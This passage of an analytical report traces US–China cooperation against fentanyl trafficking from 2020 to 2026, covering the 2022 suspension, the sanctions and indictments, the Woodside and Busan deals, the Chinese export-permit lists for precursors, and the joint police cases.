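Cooperation continued in 2020 and into 2021. In 2020 China approved a DEA request to open offices in Shanghai and in Guangzhou, which is in a province with a large chemical industry. That December a senior American customs official testified that his agency regularly shared information with Chinese police and customs to identify suspect shipments. In May 2021 a Shanghai court sentenced the trafficker Chen Jianping after a joint investigation, and China invited American officials to attend, as it had in the Hebei case.

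But cooperation had always been weaker in other areas. Even in September 2019, months after the class-wide rule, China's own narcotics commission called joint work on investigating and prosecuting fentanyl cases "extremely limited". American officials who asked to inspect suspected production sites often waited days for an answer, long enough for the operators to leave, according to Greenwood and Fashola. The DEA also asked several times, informally, for help with the case of Xianbing Gan, whom a US court convicted in 2020 of laundering money for a cartel, and it received none. When Reuters asked why, the Chinese Foreign Ministry first said that the Americans had made no request, and later that the account holders were legitimate businesses. The two countries had signed a treaty on legal assistance in 2000, but the State Department acknowledged that both countries had left many of each other's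 requests unfulfilled.

There are two main explanations for the decline in cooperation. The Congressional Research Service dates it from the May 2020 blacklisting, as does Chinese commentary such as *Partners needed in war against drugs* (Zhang 2026). Felbab-Brown and Dews say the serious deterioration came at the end of 2021 and trace it to tariffs. They say Beijing had expected Trump to lower the tariffs in return for the class-wide rule. When he did not, Xi's government waited several months to see whether Joe Biden would. Biden kept the tariffs and strengthened American alliances in East Asia. Joint prosecutions then ended, and China limited what DEA agents in the country could do.

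The later date fits the record better, since useful contact continued for at least a year after the blacklisting. The Shanghai sentence is weaker evidence of this contact because the investigation behind it must have started earlier. The tariff explanation is harder to check. In its long statement of September 2021, the embassy complained about the treatment of the institute and never mentioned tariffs, but a government that described its help as goodwill would be unlikely to admit publicly that it had expected something in return. Both grievances could have contributed, and under either explanation China's willingness to help depended on American policies that had nothing to do with drugs.

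### The suspension of August 2022

In July 2022 the Congressional Research Service wrote that cooperation appeared to have waned. A few weeks later Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. On 5 August China's foreign ministry listed eight measures in response (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drug control, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal matters and the return of illegal immigrants.

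This was a clear case of issue linkage. China's announcement did not mention any dispute over fentanyl, and Pelosi's trip had nothing to do with the drug. Felbab-Brown says that China was following its "standard script" of extending police cooperation to governments it wants good relations with and withdrawing it when relations sour. Washington had long hoped to keep police work separate from the wider rivalry.

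Less than two months after the suspension, in the same Newsweek interview, Qin said that China was ready to cooperate and asked Washington to improve relations and lift its sanctions on Chinese institutions. He called the blacklisting of the institute shocking and did not mention Taiwan.

The suspension ended what was left of information sharing and joint cases. Zhang reports that in 2017 alone, by China's count, China had passed on more than 400 leads about fentanyl purchases and more than 500 about American buyers of other new drugs. The DEA kept its offices in China, but Felbab-Brown describes August 2022 to November 2023 as a period with no counternarcotics cooperation.

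China's domestic controls, including the class-wide rule, stayed in force. Qin said in September 2022 that postal companies had to check senders' identities and screen parcels, especially those bound for the United States. In 2021, while contact was dwindling, China also scheduled synthetic cannabinoids as a class, along with 18 other new drugs, and announced that it would list six more precursors. None of the six seems to have been a fentanyl precursor, since the Congressional Research Service found no new Chinese controls on fentanyl precursors by the end of 2022.

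It is much less certain how firmly China enforced its rules during the suspension. Qin said that China had opened no criminal cases over fentanyl-type drugs since the 2019 rule, and he offered this as proof that the controls worked. But there would also have been no cases if police were not looking for them. His claim also covered only finished drugs, and the trade had moved to precursors. Felbab-Brown and Dews describe precursor sellers as operating essentially unhampered until late 2023. UN records do not settle the question, because China had reported no suspected trafficking to the INCB's incident database since 2017, long before the suspension.

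### Washington acts alone

Without Chinese help, the United States turned to measures it could take alone. The Treasury had been sanctioning Chinese traffickers for years, freezing any assets they held under American jurisdiction and barring Americans from doing business with them. It did so far more often in 2023, and the total number of people and companies sanctioned in mainland China and Hong Kong rose from just over 20 by December 2022 to more than 65 by early 2024.

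One round of US sanctions, in May 2023, targeted more than a dozen Chinese companies and citizens, some of them over pill presses and the moulds used with them. The Chinese embassy responded with the argument it used for chemicals. Its spokesman told CGTN (2023) that pill presses were "common commodities with legitimate uses" and that importing countries had a legal duty to prevent their misuse. The embassy also said the sanctions had "eroded the foundation" of counternarcotics cooperation (Caixin Global, 2023), which China had suspended nine months earlier.

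On 23 June 2023 American prosecutors announced their first charges against Chinese companies for supplying fentanyl precursors, naming four companies and eight people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges Against China-Based Chemical Manufacturing Companies* alleges that one of the companies, Amarvel Biotech of Wuhan, advertised a "Mexico hot sale" and offered to disguise shipments as dog food or motor oil. DEA informants posing as traffickers told its staff that they were making fentanyl, and later that some of their American customers had died. Prosecutors say the company still shipped more than 200 kilograms of precursors to the United States and discussed an order of several tons.

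Felbab-Brown describes the 2023 indictments as centred on a ban on material support for organised crime, the kind of law that Beijing said it lacked. But the Justice Department's summary lists trafficking, conspiracy to make fentanyl, importing precursors, customs fraud and money laundering. If American prosecutors could build a case from those offences, the lack of a material-support law looks like a weaker excuse. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the chemicals were on American control lists. However, the informants also obtained evidence that the sellers knew what their product was for, which a chemical's presence on a control list does not prove.

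Beijing was furious, mainly about the arrests. Fiji had expelled two Amarvel employees on 8 June, and the DEA brought them before a judge in Honolulu the next day. Chinese officials said that the agency had run a sting operation and "blatantly abducted" the pair, Weaver (2023) reported in the Miami Herald. The Justice Department also describes an undercover operation, but it says that Fiji expelled the two. The case also showed the limits of acting without China, since the DEA could arrest them only because they had left the country. A third Amarvel employee remained at large.

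Washington also tried to embarrass Beijing. In July 2023 it launched a Global Coalition to Address Synthetic Drug Threats with more than 80 countries, which China declined to join. On 15 September Biden added China to the annual list of major drug-producing and transit countries. Congress had recently widened the definition to include sources of precursors, and *Presidential Determination on Major Drug Transit or Major Illicit Drug Producing Countries* (Biden 2023) gives that change as the reason. It adds that inclusion does not necessarily reflect a government's efforts, and it does not list China among the three countries that had "failed demonstrably" to meet their obligations. China still minded being listed a great deal, according to Felbab-Brown, because it prides itself on being the world's toughest opponent of drugs.

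More charges followed on 3 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Eight Indictments Against China-Based Chemical Manufacturing Companies and Employees* names eight companies and twelve people, but the department announced no arrests. The Treasury sanctioned 28 people and entities the same day.

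## November 2023 to January 2025: the Woodside deal and its results

On 15 November 2023, six weeks after the October indictments, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to restart drug cooperation. China had already resumed reporting trafficking incidents to the INCB at the start of the month. The day after the meeting, China's narcotics commission issued a warning to the chemical industry, and the United States took the Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute off its trade blacklist.

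### Two versions of the deal

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that the leaders welcomed renewed cooperation against illicit drugs, "including synthetic drugs like fentanyl", and a working group to coordinate law enforcement. Biden said the aim was to keep precursors and pill presses away from drug cartels.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), covers the drug agreement in half a sentence. The presidents agreed on "the establishment of a working group on counternarcotics cooperation", which is listed right after government talks on AI. The account does not mention fentanyl, precursors or cartels, but it gives a full paragraph to Xi's complaints about American export controls, investment screening and sanctions, in which he asks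 Washington to take "tangible steps" to lift the sanctions.

Beijing had thus publicly committed to joining a group, while Washington was telling Americans that the deal would reduce the flow of chemicals. Chinese officials may have promised more in private.

The next day, the White House published a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Continues Progress on Fight Against Global Illicit Drug Trafficking* (2023), that listed what China had done. China had warned its industry and begun to act against suppliers, some of which had shut down or lost access to international payment accounts. It had also sent the INCB its first incident reports in nearly three years, though these may have gone to a different database from the one where China had reported nothing since 2017. The fact sheet does not mention the forensic institute.

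At a briefing that day, State Department spokesman Matthew Miller called the institute's blacklisting "a barrier to achieving cooperation" and said that removing it from the list was appropriate "given the steps China was willing to take" (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). Miller was openly describing an exchange, which neither government had done in 2018 with the fentanyl promise and the tariff truce.

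Chinese commentators described the delisting as a correction. *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu, 2023) quoted Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, as saying Washington was moving to "rectify its past errors".

### What the United States gave up

China had made the delisting a precondition. When American senators raised fentanyl in Beijing in October 2023, Chinese officials expressed sympathy for the victims but refused to discuss cooperation while the institute stayed on the list (Moritsugu, 2024, *U.S. and China commit to tackling fentanyl trafficking*).

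The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *Entity List Removal* (2023), gives no reason for the decision and mentions neither fentanyl nor Xinjiang. According to the notice, a committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The docket number appears to carry the date 14 November, which would mean officials had prepared the paperwork before the presidents met.

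The two governments differed on how many organizations had been removed from the Entity List. *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'* (Yang, 2023) reported that China's narcotics commission counted two, the institute and the National Narcotics Laboratory. The American notice removes one. Yu's article describes the institute as delisted "including the National Narcotics Laboratory address", which may explain the difference. If the entry covered the laboratory's address, American suppliers had reason to refuse its orders too. That would make China's old complaint about disrupted drug testing more credible than the names on the list suggest.

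Critics objected that Washington had traded away a human rights sanction. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer in the United States, told Ching that the fentanyl trade and the treatment of the Uyghurs were both grave concerns. In December four Republican senators, including the future vice-president J.D. Vance, asked the Commerce Department to restore the sanction on the institute. *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023), published by Senator Bill Hagerty's office, summarises their argument that lifting it would embolden Beijing.

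The United States made only a small material concession. The notice left in place the sanctions on the eight companies blacklisted alongside the institute, and Vanda Felbab-Brown points out that Biden made no wider strategic concessions. But the critics had a point about precedent, because by withholding police cooperation, Beijing had got Washington to lift a penalty imposed for unrelated reasons.

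### Why Beijing came back

In her April 2024 testimony (Brookings Institution, 2024), Felbab-Brown puts China's wish to stabilise relations first among its motives. Tensions were at their highest in decades, and China's economy had slowed. Both governments wanted to ease tensions, and drugs were one of the easier subjects to start with.

She also credits American pressure. Besides the indictments, the new global coalition and the listing of China as a major drug source, Washington had refused visas to Chinese officials and business executives. It is hard to tell how much this pressure contributed, since nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how it weighed these measures. Both of her explanations could be true even if Beijing had not become more worried about fentanyl.

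### The warning to industry

The twelve articles of the 16 November circular summarise existing Chinese law, including the duties of postal, courier and logistics companies, according to Xinhua's *China cautions against sale of substances capable of producing narcotics* (2023). The circular created no new offence. The narcotics commission used it to ask companies to take care with orders from the United States and Mexico, including orders for pill presses, and attached a list of 51 precursors controlled in the United States, as the South China Morning Post reported.

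The commission also warned companies selling uncontrolled chemicals about "long-arm jurisdiction" and "entrapment" by foreign police. The White House left this out when it described the circular as a warning against illicit trade. The advice was practical after the Amarvel arrests, since people who sold these chemicals had more to fear from American courts than from Chinese police. Much of the circular's deterrent effect on such sales came from the American prosecutions that Beijing condemned.

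American officials expected a good deal from the notice. They believed that a similar one in 2019 had drastically cut fentanyl shipments from China, although customs records show that most of the fall came a year earlier. But in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Counternarcotics Working Group Trip to Beijing* (2024), an official said that one listing had been enough to stop the trade in finished fentanyl and that precursors were "a much more difficult problem to solve".

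### The Counternarcotics Working Group

The Counternarcotics Working Group, which the presidents had agreed to create, first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. Jennifer Daskal, a deputy homeland security adviser at the White House, led a US delegation from the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury and from ONDCP, the White House drug policy office. The members announced beforehand included Anne Milgram, the head of the DEA, and the acting head of customs.

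Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, opened the meeting for China. According to Bloomberg's *China and US Start Working Group to Combat Flood of Fentanyl*, he called the talks "professional" and "pragmatic" and said the two sides had agreed on principles that included mutual respect and managing differences. The South China Morning Post's *China and US vow closer cooperation in fighting America's fentanyl crisis* reports that he also hoped wider cooperation would bring "more positive energy" to the relationship. Daskal told Moritsugu that there had been "a real spirit of cooperation" but that "we need to see action".

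The agenda covered joint police action, work in international bodies, the cartels' finances, and the misuse of precursors and pill presses, according to the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024). Smaller groups met the next day. Felbab-Brown reports that Chinese banks sent representatives to side meetings. One was the Bank of China. American investigators had found that launderers used it, among other institutions, for cartel money.

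The Americans wanted China to act on the leads they supplied, and eventually to find suspicious companies without being told. Officials on the January press call said Chinese regulators could look for signs such as a company advertising very large amounts of a chemical with little commercial use. They also planned to press for customer checks and accurate labels. Felbab-Brown says that China promised in Beijing to control exports of pill presses, which it had long resisted, and to cooperate against money laundering.

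Lower-level contact continued between the formal meetings. In June, ONDCP director Rahul Gupta visited Beijing. According to the White House (2024), the two sides agreed there to set up a direct line to alert each other to newly detected drugs and to keep up regular exchanges between scientists. This agreement was one of the more balanced parts of the programme, since a new synthetic drug could threaten either country.

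Senior officials met again in Washington on 31 July. Two National Security Council directors, Sarah Beran and Tiffany Eppelheimer, chaired the American side. Wei Xiaojun, head of the Ministry of Public Security's narcotics bureau, led a delegation that included officials from his ministry, the Ministry of Commerce and the customs service. According to the White House (2024), they discussed police work, illicit finance, faster scheduling, the diversion of precursors, information on new threats and international bodies. The Treasury attended for the United States, but the published list of Chinese agencies includes no financial regulator.

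In the Chinese account, relayed by Wang (2024) in *China, US deepen drug fight*, the officials reviewed progress on cases, technical exchanges, multilateral work and the removal of online advertisements, and discussed their "respective concerns". Washington's concerns were well known by then, and China's had included American sanctions and the arrest of Chinese citizens abroad.

### What China did

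| Date | Chinese measure | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Incident reports to the INCB | 145 incidents |
| November 2023 | Circular to the chemical industry | 12 articles and a list of 51 precursors controlled in the US |
| From November 2023 | Closure of precursor sellers | 25 companies |
| By June 2024 | Removal of online advertising | 14 platforms, 332 company accounts and 1,016 online shops |
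| June 2024 | Arrest in a money-laundering case | One person |
| June 2024 | New psychoactive substances added to the control list | 46 substances |
| 1 September 2024 | New controls on chemicals take effect | Seven chemicals, including three fentanyl precursors |

The figures for online advertising come from the Chinese embassy. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the Administration's Ongoing Counternarcotics Efforts* (2024), held the day before the July meeting, an official repeated them as Chinese claims and said the US government was still trying to verify them. Reporters from The Washington Post found that some Chinese platforms had begun to block searches for precursors, but they still found advertisements on a dozen platforms. One seller had disguised an advertisement as a song on SoundCloud, the German music-streaming service.

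China announced the 46 substances, including several synthetic opioids, during Gupta's visit. Felbab-Brown later said that China had also controlled nitazenes, another family of powerful opioids, as a class that summer. The Congressional Research Service dates class-wide control to after June 2025, so she may have meant individual nitazenes. China also promised to regulate xylazine, a veterinary tranquilliser that was spreading through the American drug supply.

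The controls on the three fentanyl precursors mattered more to Washington. The White House called the September rules a "valuable step forward", according to NPR's *Critics wary as China promises tighter fentanyl controls* (2024). But China was getting diplomatic credit for meeting a UN obligation about two and a half years late.

The June arrest was the first China had announced in an international drug case since the summit. American prosecutors had charged 24 people over a scheme to launder money for the Sinaloa cartel, one of Mexico's largest, and China told them it had arrested one person and was pursuing charges. The White House official said arrests like this "reverberate through the PRC system". The embassy said the two countries were working together on six trafficking cases. It also said the Americans had supplied leads about other suspected launderers, but local police had found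 no evidence that the companies involved had committed drug crimes in China.

### Why the first measures wore off

The Woodside deal frightened sellers for a few weeks. Local officials inspected premises, and suppliers stopped taking foreign orders. A salesperson at a chemical company in the central Chinese province of Hubei told The Washington Post that sales to Mexico stopped for six weeks around the time of the summit and resumed in January. A Chinese reseller in Mexico, who had worried that his stock would run out, said his suppliers started shipping again within weeks. The only difference he noticed was a false customs label on packages that used to have none.

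The newspaper spoke to only three people in the trade and could not verify their sales, but their accounts fit what American officials were seeing. A senior official told the reporters that seizures of precursors passing through the United States fell drastically in late 2023, while seizures of finished fentanyl stayed at record levels. The official thought the sellers were finding other routes. Existing stocks in Mexico could also explain part of the pattern.

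The closures affected only a small part of the trade. Strider Technologies, which analyses Chinese supply chains, counted around 1,500 businesses in China involved in the fentanyl industry. The 25 closed companies would be less than 2 percent of that total, though it includes dealers and machinery makers as well as chemical producers. Closed companies could also return. Soon after its indictment, Amarvel reappeared online as Amarveltech, and it was still advertising the same products months after the summit. An agent for another chemical company said the new local oversight consisted of adding its staff to a group chat where officials reminded them of the rules.

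Scheduling lasts longer than a warning, and once a precursor is on China's list, Beijing can no longer defend inaction by saying that its sale is legal. A Biden administration official told NPR that the controls "give us a hook to push them to do more", but this leverage is useful only if someone then brings cases. Sellers told the newspaper that they were already switching to alternative compounds, and John Coyne of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told NPR that many useful chemicals remained unregulated in China. Coyne had dismissed the September controls as "little more than a public-relations stunt", which undervalues the leverage they provide.

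### What was still missing in January 2025

Felbab-Brown had set out five tests in her April testimony: how China responded to American intelligence, whether it shared its own, whether it arrested and prosecuted people, how consistently it monitored its industry, and whether it adopted customer checks.

By October she had some good news on the first two. She told Dews in an interview that intelligence was moving in both directions, and she rated overall cooperation between 4 and 5 out of 10, up from zero before Woodside. But she described China's actions as "quite low hanging fruit" and said there were no robust prosecutions of precursor smugglers or money launderers.

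China had told Washington not to expect prosecutions, and its officials still argued that they could not prosecute sales of non-scheduled chemicals. In March 2025 they discussed the American leads in more detail at a briefing covered by Stars and Stripes (2025). They said some leads had led to a bankrupt catering firm and to a maker of bicycle parts and toys. The United States had sanctioned or indicted 40 companies and 59 people since the start of 2023, and the officials said most of the companies had never traded in scheduled chemicals.

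Bad leads are a real obstacle, and police in any country would complain about them. The second point is much weaker because it leaves out the non-scheduled chemicals at the centre of the dispute.

China had made no progress on customer checks either. Felbab-Brown and Dews wrote in October 2024 that the United States still wanted China to adopt them. Such checks would burden every chemical exporter, whereas adding 46 substances to a list required little from companies that made none of them.

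Progress on finance was limited for similar reasons. Chinese bankers had attended meetings and police had arrested one suspect, but American investigators had previously been able to see little of what happened inside China's banks, and a serious joint inquiry would have required Beijing to open some of the banks' records. The published results do not show that the two governments worked together more easily on finance, though China's own interest in stopping capital flight might have been expected to help.

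Even the simpler work had gaps. The promise was to control pill-press exports, but the White House's July account mentions only a warning to industry. When Biden left office, China had still not added to its own list the two fentanyl precursors that UN member states had put under international control in 2024.

### Was China cooperating in good faith?

American officials gave China some credit but pressed for more. After the first Working Group meeting, Todd Robinson, the assistant secretary of state responsible for narcotics, said China's initial steps were "Absolutely" significant but not enough (Tandon, 2024, *US praises China action on fentanyl but sees political risks*). In Beijing in April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked for prosecutions of people selling chemicals and equipment for fentanyl. In June a senior official was still encouraging China to make "public arrests".

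Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, thought the administration was being naive. He said on a podcast that China saw no benefit in disrupting the trade, apart from an occasional symbolic act to show that it wanted stable relations. In April 2024 a House committee on China reported that Chinese authorities were subsidising exports of fentanyl precursors, which Beijing denied. The White House official said in July that the administration had no information to support the finding.

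Rubio's description fits the warnings and the single arrest fairly well, but it fits the scheduling less well, because controls on precursors are permanent and expose Chinese sellers to punishment at home. Complete insincerity also wouldn't explain why the two countries exchanged intelligence. China was doing real work, but mostly work that the Ministry of Public Security could order from Beijing without a new law or a conflict with industry.

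Other experts doubted that even a full effort by China would be enough. Jonathan Caulkins of Carnegie Mellon University told NPR that fentanyl production was unlikely to be disrupted for long, because precursors are widely available and fairly easy to make. Greg Midgette of the University of Maryland expected suppliers to adapt within China or move to countries with weaker rules. Felbab-Brown named India as the most obvious replacement. She still wanted China to prosecute traffickers, and said it should be judged by how determined it was to pursue them, since no country could eliminate the trade.

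The arrangement also depended on calm in the rest of the US–China relationship. Robinson expected that another Chinese balloon over the United States, like the one that had caused a crisis in early 2023, or another congressional visit to Taiwan could "blow it all up", so he planned to get as much done as quickly as possible. That favoured notices and control lists over financial investigations and prosecutions, which can take years. Cooperation continued through Taiwan's election in January 2024, and American officials thought Beijing had reacted with relative restraint. But Felbab-Brown warned Congress that April that China was unlikely to stop subordinating drug cooperation to its wider strategy, and that a new crisis could end the cooperation again.

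## 2025 and 2026: tariffs, export permits and joint police cases

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within two weeks made fentanyl a trade dispute, starting with a tariff on Chinese goods in general. Joe Biden's administration had obtained Chinese help partly through a small concession, delisting the forensic institute.

### The fentanyl tariffs

Trump's order of 1 February 2025 put an extra 10 percent tariff on Chinese products, and in March he doubled it to 20 percent. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents wide control over foreign transactions once they declare a national emergency. He also ended duty-free entry for low-value parcels from China, arguing that traffickers used them. Almost no finished fentanyl was still coming directly from China, so the parcel rule made more sense as a measure against pill-making equipment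 and the precursors that pass through the United States on their way to Mexico.

From 4 March, Beijing announced retaliatory tariffs on American chicken, wheat, corn, cotton, soybeans, pork, beef, dairy products and other farm goods, and put some American companies on trade blacklists, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

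In the same month, the State Council Information Office published its policy paper defending China's record on fentanyl. China had still not scheduled the two precursors that UN member states put under international control in 2024. China's foreign minister accused Washington of repaying goodwill with tariffs, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). The Chinese government has argued that the tariffs "dealt a heavy blow" to drug cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

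The US tariff did not stop China from tightening its own rules. By mid-2025, while the tariff was still in force, China had scheduled the two fentanyl precursors it had not yet controlled. It later controlled two other families of synthetic opioids, nitazenes and orphines, as classes. China retaliated against the tariff mainly by taxing US farm goods, rather than by suspending drug cooperation as it had in 2022 during a dispute over Taiwan. One likely reason is that another suspension would have seemed to confirm Trump's accusation.

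It is unclear how much the tariff influenced the new scheduling. The 1988 UN convention already required China to control the two precursors. China took about two and a half years to schedule the previous three, but no more than eighteen months to schedule these. The faster pace is consistent with American pressure, but also with the talks on faster scheduling that the two governments had held under Biden. When they reached a first trade deal in Geneva in May 2025, both promised "aggressive actions" against the flow of precursors to drug producers in North America, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*.

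### The bargain in South Korea

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. Trump agreed to halve the fentanyl tariff from 20 percent to 10 percent, effective 10 November (Walczyk 2025, *U.S. & China Trade Talks*). The White House said that, in return, China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and "strictly control" exports of certain others to every country.

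The two leaders had never traded drug cooperation for so specific a concession. The tariff truce of 2018 and the delisting of 2023 had been looser exchanges. This time the United States agreed to a set reduction in a tariff that existed only because of fentanyl.

Even so, nobody can work out how much the chemical controls alone were worth, because the deal covered much more. China agreed to suspend its retaliation, buy soybeans and hold back sweeping new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need and whose supply China dominates. The United States suspended for one year a rule extending its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, along with measures against Chinese shipping. Each government was partly offering to lift pressure it had recently created. The deal halved the fentanyl tariff from its September level, but compared with January 2025,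 China still faced an extra 10 percent tariff and had taken on a new duty to control chemicals.

Weeks later, in November, Chinese agencies led by the Ministry of Commerce began to require permits for exports of 13 fentanyl precursors to the United States, Mexico and Canada. These were China's first such controls on shipments to North America.

### How an export permit differs from scheduling

When China schedules a precursor, the control applies inside the country as well as at the border, and to exports wherever they are going. The export permit list is much narrower. As far as that list is concerned, a company in Hubei can sell a listed chemical to a perfume maker in Shanghai, or ship it to Brazil, without asking anyone. It needs a permit only if it ships the chemical to a country that the list names for it. (China already had such a list for Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan.)

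In Fulcrum's *Sino-US Action Against Drugs Keeps Functional Cooperation High*, the Peking University scholar Zha explains that, under the permit rules, China also does not release a listed chemical until the authorities in the destination country have approved the shipment. An official in Mexico City should therefore be able to stop a sale to a front company, as long as the exporter has declared the sale honestly.

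This arrangement avoided much of the old argument about non-scheduled chemicals. A permit system does not ban the chemicals, and it requires the importing government to act, which addresses two of the objections Ambassador Qin Gang raised in 2022. It also gives Chinese police a rule to enforce, since a company that ships a listed chemical to Mexico without a permit has broken Chinese rules regardless of what it knew about its customer.

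Traffickers can get around the list in three ways, and they were already used to exploiting similar weaknesses. A seller can put a false name on the package, as some did after the Woodside summit, switch to a chemical that is not on the list, or send the goods through a broker in a country the list does not name. Chinese regulators confirmed in September 2026 that exports of the listed substances to other countries need no permit, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). The permit list therefore does not deliver the worldwide controls that the White House described after Busan. China's controls apply to all destinations only for the precursors it has scheduled.

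### The list grows after the tariff falls

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court invalidated the tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA, including those on Chinese products. The ruling ended the remaining half of the fentanyl tariff. China thus gained tariff relief without making any new concession, when it might otherwise have had to offer further controls in return.

It added to the permit list anyway.

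| Date | Chemicals needing a permit for North America | Trump–Xi meeting at about that time | American fentanyl tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | Busan, October 2025 | Cut from 20 to 10 percent |
| May 2026 | 16 | Beijing, May 2026 | None since February |
| 22 September 2026 | 18 | Washington, later that week | None |

The September change took effect the day it was announced and also covers salts of the listed chemicals. Five agencies, including the customs administration and the Ministry of Public Security, issued it jointly.

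China took other steps around the same two meetings. In May it warned companies to keep eight chemicals, some of which can be used to make fentanyl, out of drug production. In September it issued a similar warning about tartaric acid and medetomidine, a veterinary sedative. Similar warnings after the Woodside summit had quickly lost their effect.

New guidelines for fentanyl cases in China could last longer. China's supreme court, its chief prosecuting body and the Ministry of Public Security issued them before the September summit. They set thresholds for conviction and sentencing and define which fentanyl-related substances Chinese law covers. Clear thresholds make it easier for a local prosecutor to bring a case and harder to justify dropping one. The thresholds matter less for companies that sell only precursors, unless prosecutors can tie the sale to a fentanyl offence.

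### What the sequence shows about leverage

There is a reasonable case that the tariff worked. Beijing had resisted American demands over non-scheduled chemicals for years. More than a year of talks under Biden produced warnings, closures and some scheduling, but no licensing of exports of these chemicals. Xi agreed to license them nine months after Trump's first tariff, and the United States lowered the tariff at once. It is hard to believe that the timing was an accident. The permit list was probably the most useful thing China had done about precursors since 2019.

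China first retaliated against the tariff, and the permits came only when Trump offered to remove part of it, so the tariff did not simply force China to give way. The tariff also cannot explain what happened after February 2026. If it had been the only thing keeping China cooperating, Beijing should have stalled that spring, but it added five more chemicals to the list.

One explanation is that Washington still had plenty to bargain with. The wider trade truce ran until 10 November 2026, and if it lapsed, both governments could bring back the measures they had suspended. Older American tariffs on Chinese goods rested on Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the government penalise unfair trade practices, so the ruling on IEEPA did not remove them. American officials said repeatedly that they meant to use Section 301 to replace the tariffs they had lost. gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade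 Truce by Two Months* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, nine months after the ruling, China's tariff commission still described the replacement as something Washington intended to do, and warned that China would adjust its countermeasures depending on what Washington did. The prospect of replacement tariffs gave Chinese officials a reason to avoid a new quarrel over fentanyl.

The other explanation is diplomatic. Leaders like to have something to announce when they meet, and adding two or three chemicals to a control list is easy for Beijing. China has expanded the permit list only around meetings between Trump and Xi. Chinese agencies may well have picked the chemicals because traffickers had switched to them, but that doesn't explain the timing, since traffickers don't switch chemicals to fit the dates of summits. If the meetings decide when China acts, the list could fall behind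 the chemicals traffickers use in a year when the leaders don't meet.

Zha is more hopeful. He argues that the two countries have made drug cooperation work "even without progress on high-level political matters" and that it is moving from diplomacy to ordinary police work. The police cases partly support this, but every addition to the permit list coincided with high-level politics. There has also been no crisis since Busan on the scale of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so nobody knows whether the police work would survive one.

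In testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Liu credited Biden with rebuilding the channels between the two governments and Trump with making fentanyl a top bargaining issue. Liu judged that neither had yet produced enforcement that was measurable, durable and able to adapt. That seems right. Tariff pressure is better suited to getting Beijing to issue a rule, whose date and text both governments can check, than to making provincial police investigate small chemical sellers year after year, which outsiders can hardly observe.

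Fentanyl had also lost some of its prominence in Washington. In November 2025 the White House listed the promise to halt precursors first among China's commitments. Its fact sheet on the May 2026 summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran but not fentanyl. According to a separate White House account quoted by Fox News, the presidents did stress the need "to build on progress" in ending the flow of precursors when they met in Beijing. Either Washington was satisfied with China's progress, or it had moved on to subjects where it expected to gain more.

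### Police cooperation resumes

The United States had already reduced its own police presence in China. In 2024 the DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou, which Beijing had approved only four years earlier, but kept those in Beijing and Hong Kong. The agency never publicly explained the decision, though its head at the time, Anne Milgram, reportedly told staff that it was short of resources.

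In December 2025 the Ministry of Public Security said that the two countries had jointly investigated "multiple cases", but gave no details. More information came out in 2026, beginning with a meeting in Colorado Springs from 10 to 12 February, the eleventh session of an intelligence exchange that began in 2002. The two sides had therefore met less than once every two years on average.

The officials discussed drug trends in both countries, precursors, pill presses, online advertising and illicit finance, and they agreed on "concrete next steps", according to the DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People's Republic of China Hold Bilateral*. The agency did not publish the steps, so the makeup of the Chinese delegation is more informative. It included prosecutors, as well as staff from provincial police bureaus and the central bank, the People's Bank of China. The published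 list for the July 2024 talks had named no Chinese financial regulator. Provincial police matter because they would have to visit the chemical companies.

FBI director Kash Patel met Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, in Beijing in July 2026, and they agreed to deepen police exchanges. In August a court in Wuhan convicted a father and son in a case that began with an American tip. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that the father, surnamed Xia, received six years and his son five and a half. They had organised the illegal sale of 123 batches of controlled stimulants for more than 1.69 million yuan, roughly a quarter of a million dollars.

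American officials had been asking for Chinese prosecutions since 2019, and the Xia case was one, with names, sentences and sums. According to China Economic Net's *China firmly committed to global drug-control cooperation* (2026), the DEA sent the tip in June 2023, when China had suspended cooperation. The verdict came more than three years later. Xinhua describes the two men as traffickers in precursors but says they sold controlled stimulants, so the case may have had nothing to do with fentanyl. The court convicted them of "illegal operations", a broad business offence. Vanda Felbab-Brown had long argued that China could use such general offences against chemical sellers. The case supports her only in part, because these goods were already controlled.

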